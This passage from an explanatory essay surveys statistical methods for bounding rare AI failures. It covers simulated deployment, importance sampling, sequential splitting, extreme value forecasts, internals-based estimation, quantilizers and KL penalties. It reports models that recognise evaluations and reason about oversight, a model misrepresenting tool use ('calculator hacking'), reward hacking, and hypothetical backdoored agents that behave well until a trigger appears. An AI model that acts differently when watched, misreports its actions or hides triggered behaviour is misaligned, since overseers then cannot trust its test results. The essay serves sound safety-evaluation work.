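Counting works well when failures are fairly common and mild enough that society can tolerate a few while the record grows. For a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, where one failure per thousand miles may be acceptable, Zhao and colleagues calculate that fewer than a thousand miles without a failure can be enough, given a strong prior belief. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles by the time of *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). If a given kind of accident has never occurred in a record of that length, its rate can be bounded at about one per 7 million miles. That bound is useful for ordinary crashes, but it is still about 14 times the fatality rate of human drivers, so the record is too short to show that the cars cause deaths as rarely as human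 drivers do.

### Hunting for faults and estimating a rate

Three million tasks without a failure support a bound of one in a million only if they resemble the tasks customers will submit. Many safety tests deliberately use tasks that don't. Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, testers look for hard and suspicious cases to find and remove faults. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use. He compares debug testing to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner finds difficult, and acceptance testing to a driving exam.

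A count of discovered faults shows little about how often a system will fail. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years of use, on average. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

To get a failure probability, an assessor has to weight each kind of input by its frequency in the operational profile:

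probability of failure = Σ P(x) × F(x),

where P(x) is the share of real use that consists of input x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. The weights can matter as much as the system. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A customer whose questions were nine-tenths of the easier kind would see about 13% wrong answers, while one with the opposite mix would see 41%.

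Testers who try 3,000 known attacks and see none succeed haven't shown that fewer than 1 in 1,000 customer requests will cause harm, because the attacks aren't a random sample of those requests. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a deliberately skewed sample by reweighting its results, a technique called importance sampling, but they have to know how the sample differs from real use.

### OpenAI's simulated deployment

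OpenAI has tried to predict how often a new model will misbehave by testing it on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model graded them for known kinds. The team used the share of replies with a given misbehaviour as the forecast. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecast.

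The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. Across 60 forecasts for the three later models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the team predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, its forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts.

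A high correlation is easier to get when the categories differ greatly in frequency. Among GPT-5.4's replies, invented facts were about 87 times as common as unsafe help with self-harm, so even a crude forecast would get much of the ranking right. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would do better. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), mainly because many rates had hardly changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half.

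The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but users got 35.2, about 21 times as many. A forecast that assumed no change in the rate would have been 11. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real service. With the effect of those differences removed, the largest error in any category was about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed the suspected main cause, a difference in how they generated replies.

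The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They audited around 700,000 real conversations and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times. To be 95% sure that every kind at the threshold rate would appear that often, they needed an expected count of about 20 for each, which set the threshold at 20 ÷ 700,000, or 0.00286%. If the audit were looking for one specified failure and were certain to notice a single case, the threshold would fall to 3 ÷ 700,000, or 0.0004%. A misbehaviour just under OpenAI's threshold would occur nearly 29 times a day in the agent with a million daily tasks.

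The only positive evidence that the audit can find something new comes from calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team found it when they later audited a simulation of that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

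Most of the data came from ordinary chats. The researchers left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other services, and letting an unreleased model do that on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. Without extra help, the imitation was so poor that a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model was given the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

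### Errors that a larger count does not remove

Suppose the developer reports 3 million clean test tasks and claims a bound of one in a million, but its testers produced the tasks by rewording 30,000 originals a hundred times each. If the agent always passes or fails all the versions of a task together, the testers have run only 30,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 10,000. When results within a group are only partly alike, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

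n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of tests in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3 million tests are worth about 275,000, and the bound rises to about 11 in a million. The developer can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures in it, so it has to justify an assumption. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even the slightest correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

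Each of the 3 million tasks also has to be judged clean or not, usually by another AI model. If this grader catches a fraction s of failures, the bound after n apparently clean tasks is 3 ÷ (sn). A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the bound, and one that never catches a certain kind of failure leaves that kind without any bound, however long the test. In an example from an Anthropic paper that Business Standard reported on in November 2026, an AI judge may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even though the reply also contains harmful information. Checking the grader by hand has the same statistical limit. If people review 3,000 replies that the grader passed and find no failures, they have shown only that it misses failures in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 replies.

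Many tests also end before the failure appears. Anthropic gives the example of a user who plans a romance scam and presents it, message by message, as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless alone. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user through a whole conversation and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. OpenAI's simulation covers only the next reply, but Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

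Customers may also start using the agent differently after the test. Suppose one in a million test tasks is of a certain kind, and a new feature raises that share to one in a thousand. The 3 million clean tests would include only about three tasks of that kind, and three clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% on such tasks. The bound for the whole service would then rise from one in a million to more than 600 in a million, even though the model hasn't changed. Conservative Bayesian methods can carry over only a little evidence from the old conditions. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving vehicle moves to a setting that is probably no more dangerous than its old one. After 200 clean trials there, adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence only from 84% to 90%.

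Evaluation awareness can make nearly all of a clean test record uninformative. If the agent behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them, then only 30,000 of the 3 million tasks show how it would behave in real use. The bound is then 1 in 10,000 at best, because the tests it didn't recognise may not be typical.

Models can recognise most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during its tasks. In tests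 for scheming and cheating, 1.2% to 26.8% of cases included a statement that it was being evaluated, and 62% to 76% included reasoning about how it was being overseen. In real conversations, the figures were 0.018% and 0.12%.

In simulated deployments, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. In later data from March 2026, about 2 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 stated that the model was in an evaluation, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.2. These counts miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

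Using real conversations removes most of the cues that a model is being tested, but very few real conversations give it an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Testers usually have to invent such an opportunity, and invented situations are the ones models most easily recognise as tests.

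## Estimating failures too rare to observe

The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests without a failure. Statisticians can estimate much smaller probabilities from the same number of tests, but only by relying partly on an assumption about where failures occur or how quickly they become rarer.

A failure can be rare because few requests cause it, or because a request causes it only occasionally. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request a thousand times and then answer it. The formula that weights each request by its share of real use therefore needs Q(x), the chance that the model's reply to request x is harmful, in place of the 0 or 1 for x. Some methods below estimate Q(x) for one request at a time, while others vary the request.

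### Sampling from an altered model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how misleading a single reply can be. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse. For each request, they generated one reply by taking the model's most likely token at every step. They then sampled 10,000 replies at random and used a grading model to identify the harmful ones.

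| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader errors may account for some of the increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if every reply were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes.

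Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by reweighting replies from an altered copy of the model that is more willing to give harmful answers. If the original model gives reply y with probability p(y) and the altered one with probability q(y), then k replies from the altered model give the estimate

Q(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) ÷ q(yᵢ),

where h(yᵢ) is 1 if the i-th reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

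Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives each of those harmful replies a thousand times as often. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each is weighted by 0.001 to correct for the higher frequency, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the original model would probably have included no harmful ones.

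The altered model must differ enough from the original that failures are no longer rare, but not so much that it mostly produces failures the original would hardly ever produce, because the estimate then depends on a few replies with large weights. Angell and colleagues automated the search for a good balance. With 500 to 1,000 replies per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The method also worked for estimating flattery and invented facts.

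This agreement is weaker evidence for the smallest probabilities. A single harmful reply in 10,000 is consistent with a true probability from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. The researchers also excluded requests that produced no harmful replies among the 10,000 ordinary ones. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would usually be excluded, and if it was included, the direct estimate would be at least ten times too high.

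Even an accurate estimate for one request can be a poor predictor of failures in real use, because customers word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. They estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability that Phi-4 would comply with a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the worst rewording, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. If customers used the original and the 25 rewordings equally often, the average probability would be at least about 6 in 100,000. Direct sampling also showed that wording matters. In one test with 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

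### Learning where a model fails

Importance sampling can also vary the requests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often three models give wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They wrote each problem as a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions, and treated every version as equally likely. They counted a version as a failure if the model's most common answer among several attempts was wrong.

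The failures turned out to be concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by one OpenAI open-weight model occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. An evaluator who knew this could test that fraction more often, and the cross-entropy method is a way to learn such patterns automatically. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of versions, at first with every value of every blank equally likely.
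2. Find the versions that the model gets wrong.
3. Make the values that appear in those versions more likely, allowing for how often the current distribution draws them.
4. Repeat with the new distribution, and after the last round use it for importance sampling.

In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer model runs than with uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. In another case, the reduction was only 3.7-fold when they took the most common of 4 answers, but 16.4-fold when they took the most common of 16, because voting removes random slips and leaves systematic errors. For failure rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. That was precise enough to show that one model failed 2.4 times as often as another on a template where both scored above 99.9%.

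The method depends on seeing some failures early, because the algorithm leaves the distribution unchanged if a batch contains none. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. They also had a known answer for every problem and could list all the inputs, advantages that an assessor of catastrophic risk would lack.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

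Sequential splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Let E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₘ be increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, with the failure itself as the last. Then

P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(Eₘ given Eₘ₋₁).

For example, an evaluator might want to know how often random prompts make a model write an extremely long reply. She tests 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies, whose shortest reply sets the first threshold. She then makes small random changes to the surviving prompts, accepting them at rates that preserve the original distribution and rejecting any that take a reply below the threshold. Once she has 1,000 prompts again, she keeps the top 100 and sets a higher threshold. If she passes five thresholds this way and 30% of the last group produces an extremely long reply, the estimated probability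 is

0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 0.000003,

or 3 in a million.

She has used 5,500 tests, 1,000 at the start and 900 new ones after each threshold. If the prompts in each group were independent, the standard error would be about 22% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 7 million tests to match that precision. The real error is usually larger, because the later prompts all descend from a few survivors and resemble one another.

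In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in a method called RARETRAP. They looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and for replies that repeat themselves almost completely. Both are rare for most models and waste computing power. The method needs only a model's replies, so the researchers could test commercial models as well as ten open-weight ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium reasoning setting, they used 3,700 tests to estimate a probability of 2.3 in 10,000 that a reply would reach 6,000 tokens. In all four cases where they compared the method with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that those comparisons cover.

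Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Their prompts are strings of 40 tokens, made by using a helper model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text. Such prompts are so unlike normal requests that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the helper model changes the distribution of prompts, and therefore the estimate. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of a very long reply was 54.5% with the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% with that of a small Qwen model. The two figures don't conflict, because they refer to different populations of prompts. The method is useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but the developer with a million daily tasks can't use the result in its yearly calculation.

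Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually on the way to failure. Reply length usually provides one, but the search can still stall. In a variation on one experiment, two successive thresholds were equal, and the researchers reported no probability after six levels. An agent that behaves well until it sees a particular password would offer no intermediate steps, so the evaluator could rank millions of its harmless actions without getting any closer to the harmful one.

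### Forecasting the worst request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how risk grows when a model handles far more requests than its testers tried. They work with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a specified unwanted behaviour (the quantity Q(x) above). A larger set of requests is likely to contain a worse one, and extreme value theory describes how the maximum grows. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that n independent requests include at least one above τ is

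1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Testers can't measure F(τ) directly when only one request in a million exceeds τ, so they have to extend the pattern they see in the upper part of their sample. Extreme value theory helps because, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three known families.

An example shows how much depends on that extension. Suppose the elicitation probability is above 1 in a million for 100 of 1,000 test requests, above 1 in 100,000 for 10 of them, and above 1 in 10,000 for one. If the pattern continues, one request in a million will have at least a 10% chance of producing the behaviour. A service with a million requests a day then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such request each day. But if some feature of the model keeps every elicitation probability below 1 in 1,000, the service will never receive one. The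 1,000 test results would look much the same in both cases.

The forecast also requires an elicitation probability for every test request. Angell and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues found repeated sampling took too much computation, so they substituted the probability that the model writes one particular hand-written reply. This is easy to calculate, but a model can give harmful help in many other words. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the test set and both came from rewording the same 309 requests. They also read F(τ) directly from the test set instead of extending it, so the result doesn't validate forecasts far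 beyond the data.

Jones and colleagues varied only the number of requests and assumed that deployment would bring the same kinds of request as testing. They note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model and that users may find new uses for it. To reduce this problem, they suggest also tracking the largest elicitation probability during deployment. A developer could then see it rising before the behaviour appeared and check whether the forecast still fitted.

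### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling on requests doesn't work when nobody can find a request that causes the failure. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to estimate the probability from the network's internal workings instead. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates the idea with SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the chance that a random input will produce it by treating the output as random, which gives 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

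The most ambitious use Wu and Hilton propose for such a method is on a model that uses clues in its input to distinguish training from deployment and behaves well only in training. Testers may never reproduce the clue that would trigger its bad behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give every input the model might receive in deployment some probability, however small, and then estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over that distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Developers might also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, that amounts to training on the failures that the search finds. A method based on the model's internals could, in principle, also reduce failures that no search had found.

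Wu and Hilton ran the first experiments on networks with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial models. They drew random text from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, in which each token was independent of the others. A "failure" meant that the network predicted one particular token next. To learn the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, they ran each network on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

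Their main method based on internals starts from the network's final activations, the numbers from which it calculates its prediction. It splits the activations from each run i into a part aᵢ, along a direction that favours the chosen token, and a remainder bᵢ. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so that n runs yield n² artificial cases, and estimates

probability ≈ (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives the chosen token) ÷ n².

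Recombining the two parts across 65,536 runs could provide up to 4.3 billion artificial cases, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. But this assumes that the two parts are independent. If a large first part tends to occur with a remainder that cancels it, the artificial cases will include combinations that the network never produces.

In these tests, two importance sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs did better than the methods based on the model's internals, and all of them beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still favour further work on internals, because some failures may be impossible to find by searching.

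Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the earlier study's scores relied on an adjustment that developers couldn't make in practice. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The scoring formula couldn't handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs the estimate wouldn't know.

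Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that accepts estimates of zero and lets the evaluator set the penalty for underestimates. They also tested a new method that applies sequential splitting to activations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly tied with it on the two-layer network. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the earlier method based on recombined activations could do better, because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method may suit cautious audits of catastrophic risk, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough to be an upper bound.

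The new method searches a simplified model of the activations, fitted to ordinary runs, and assumes that the model also holds at the extremes. If it doesn't, the estimate can be wrong. The SHA-256 example has a similar limitation. Treating the output as random works because a good hash function doesn't favor any particular string, but a network with a hidden trigger does. An estimator that treats the network's parts as unrelated could miss the connection that makes the network dangerous.

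### Failures the sampler never reaches

An importance-sampling estimate can be far too low even when its margin of error is small. Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful reply. It openly gives dangerous instructions once in a million replies and subtly sabotaged advice once in 10,000. An evaluator alters the model so that it openly gives dangerous instructions in 10% of replies, but the change also reduces sabotaged advice to one reply in a million.

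Among 10,000 replies from the altered model, about 1,000 contain open instructions. Each has a weight of 1 in 100,000, so the estimate is one in a million, with a standard error of about 3%. The sample has a 99% chance of containing no sabotaged reply. In that case, the evaluator would report this seemingly precise estimate when the true figure is about 101 in a million.

In the remaining 1% of cases, at least one sabotaged reply appears, usually just one. Its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1%, which is 100 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions. But the evaluator runs it once, and most of the time she couldn't tell from her results that the estimate was wrong.

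She can protect herself by drawing some replies from the original model. Kim and colleagues do something similar by mixing the original distribution of problems into the learned one, which also keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If 5,000 of the 10,000 replies come from the unaltered model, the chance of seeing at least one sabotaged reply rises from 1% to about 39%. But only those 5,000 replies can reveal failures that the altered model never shows, so the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 6 in 10,000 for such failures. Importance sampling can measure a known kind of failure at much lower rates, but it can't rule out an unknown kind at those rates without a separate argument that the altered model would reveal it.

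Splitting has the same weakness. If the evaluator ranks replies by how openly harmful they are, she will discard the sabotaged ones in the first round. Extreme value forecasts are vulnerable too, because a sample with no requests of a dangerous kind gives no information about how bad that kind can be.

### From single replies to catastrophes

The smallest probability checked in these experiments is about one in a billion, for a very small network choosing a single token. At that probability, the 4.3 billion direct samples would contain only about four occurrences, so the true probability could be from about a quarter to two and a half times the measured one. For harmful replies from ordinary language models, the direct checks go down to about 1 in 10,000. The developer with a million daily tasks needs a per-task risk of about one in 3.7 trillion.

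The events are also much simpler than a catastrophe. A grader can judge a reply by reading it, but whether an agent's actions lead to a disaster depends on what other software and people do next. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending importance sampling to conversations, which uses a simulated user and multiplies the weights from every turn, but they leave experiments with agents to future work.

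Long tasks would make those weights unstable. The developer's agent takes about a thousand actions per task. If the altered agent's probability for each action is typically 10% above or below the original's, the differences largely cancel, but the product of a thousand ratios would still typically differ from 1 by a factor of about 24 either way. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. The evaluator could steady the weights by altering the agent less, but then she would see fewer of the failures she was trying to find.

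## Keeping an agent close to behaviour known to be safe

A developer that can't measure its agent's risk directly may be able to bound it by comparing the agent with something safer. Suppose people have done the same work for years, and the developer has good reason to believe that they cause a catastrophe in only one task in a billion. If it can prove that its agent is never more than a hundred times as likely as those people to take any particular action, the agent's risk is at most one in ten million per task. The bound covers every kind of catastrophe, including kinds nobody has thought of.

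A base policy is a reference way of acting whose risk the developer assumes is low. It can be the way people do the work or a program that imitates them. An agent that copied the base policy exactly would have the same risk and the same skill, so the developer has to let the agent depart from it to do better.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent ranks the base policy's actions by how useful they look, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's choices, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the highest-ranked action.

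The random choice protects against mistakes in the score. In MIRI's example, a maximizer told to win money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base policy to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) the chance that the action leads to a catastrophe. The quantilizer discards some actions and makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up all the actions gives

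Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's risk, and the sum on the right is the base policy's risk. If the base risk is one in a billion and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten million. The developer does not need to know c(a) to use this bound. No other design with the same guarantee has a higher expected score, because the guarantee limits the probability of each action to D(a) ÷ q, and the quantilizer already gives the best actions that maximum probability.

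The same inequality also limits success. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will solve it at most once in 10,000. On routine work the loss is smaller. If the scores follow a bell curve, actions in the top half average 0.8 standard deviations above the base policy's mean, and sampling from them at most doubles the risk. The average rises to 1.8 standard deviations for the top 10%, 2.7 for the top 1% and 3.4 for the top 0.1%, so each further tenfold increase in permitted risk adds less than one standard deviation.

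*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. By the true measure, quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks but seldom beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator. On the other two tasks, a driving problem and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

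The pinball game was the only one of the three that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers had to learn the base policy from samples and only approximated the ideal version. A small q makes this harder, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

### Many small choices

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes every step of a task separately. Suppose a task has ten steps, q is 0.1 at each, and the base policy's risk over the whole task is one in a billion. Each choice can make a given sequence of actions ten times as likely, so ten choices can make it 10¹⁰ times as likely. The bound is then 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The risk can actually rise by that factor. If a catastrophe happens exactly when all ten actions come from the top tenth, the base policy causes it once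 in ten billion tasks and the quantilizer causes it every time.

The agent can avoid this by ranking complete ten-step plans and choosing at random from the best tenth of them. It chooses only once, so the risk rises at most tenfold, to one in 100 million. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the scores of the ten steps are independent, follow the same bell curve and add up to the plan's score. The gain is the average improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of a single step's score.

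| Rule | Largest multiple of the base risk | Gain over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% at every step | 10 billion | 17.5 |
| Top 10% of whole plans | 10 | 5.5 |
| Top 79.4% at every step | 10 | 3.6 |

Ranking whole plans works better than loosening each step for the same guarantee, but it gives up more than two-thirds of what the unsafe rule would have gained. A whole plan must also specify how the agent will respond to anything it might find.

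The problem returns when the agent does many tasks. If each task can cause a catastrophe only on its own, the risks add up. At a risk of one in ten million per task, the developer's 365 million tasks a year could cause about 36 catastrophes. To meet its yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 with q = 0.01, the developer would need a base policy with a risk of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per task.

Harm that builds up across tasks is worse, because a series of ordinary-looking tasks can multiply the risk as the ten steps did. The bound would hold for the whole year if the agent treated the year as one plan and chose from the top 1% of such plans. But under the same bell-curve assumptions, the average gain would shrink to about 0.00014 standard deviations per task, making the agent almost indistinguishable from the people it imitates.

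Developers already use best-of-n sampling, which is similar to a quantilizer. A language model writes n answers, and a reward model trained to score quality picks the one it scores highest. If the language model writes a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that any of the n answers is harmful is at most np. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a softer version that chooses among the n answers at random but favours higher scores. Its strength can be adjusted from a purely random pick to ordinary best-of-n.

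Filtering out unsafe answers before choosing the one with the highest reward score helps less than you would expect from the filter's error rate. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses cases where an unsafe answer passes a learned filter and is then chosen for its high score. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is unsafe but passes the filter, and the reward model always scores such an answer highest. Choosing the best of 10 answers will return an unsafe one about 0.1% of the time, and choosing the best of 1,000 will do so about 9.5% of the time. The analysis also applies to an agent's whole course of action if the agent draws each candidate independently from a fixed base policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by lowering the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about.

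### Limiting the average divergence

Developers of language models have commonly used a different limit. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained agent takes action a with probability P(a) and the base policy takes it with probability D(a), the divergence is

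KL = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) ÷ D(a)],

measured in units called nats. The logarithm is large when the agent does something the base policy would rarely do, but the sum averages it over everything the agent does.

To see what this means for a catastrophe, sort all outcomes into those with a catastrophe and those without. Merging outcomes into groups can't increase the divergence. If the base policy causes a catastrophe with probability p and the agent with probability r, then

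r × ln(r ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − r) ÷ (1 − p)] ≤ the KL budget.

With p at one in a billion and a budget of 1 nat, r can be as high as 5.9%, which makes the agent 59 million times as likely as the base policy to cause a catastrophe. This fits within the budget because the natural logarithm of 59 million is only about 18, and it has a weight of about 6% in the average.

| KL budget in nats | Highest probability of a catastrophe (base risk one in a billion) |
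|---|---|
| 0.00000036 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 97% |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Another agent with the same divergence could cause a catastrophe with a probability of 25%, compared with one in ten million for the quantilizer. To get the quantilizer's bound from a KL budget alone, a developer would need the budget in the first row, which leaves the agent almost no room to improve on the base policy.

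A fixed penalty can give a better guarantee than a budget, at least in theory. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the agent that maximises reward minus b times the divergence. Its probabilities are proportional to D(a) × exp(reward ÷ b). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than exp(1/b) times as likely. For b = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which raises a base risk of one in a billion to at most about 22 in a million. For b = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, and the bound on the same risk is 49%. But real training only approximates this agent, and we can't tell from the formula how closely.

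*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. It also derives the maximum reward at each level of divergence, and best-of-n came close to that maximum in its experiments. A developer might therefore get best-of-n's stronger guarantee with little loss of reward, but would have to generate n answers to each prompt.

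### When the base policy is a learned imitation

Even a perfect limit on divergence from an imitator may not keep the agent close to the people being imitated. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that training penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out things people do, but much less for allowing things they never do.

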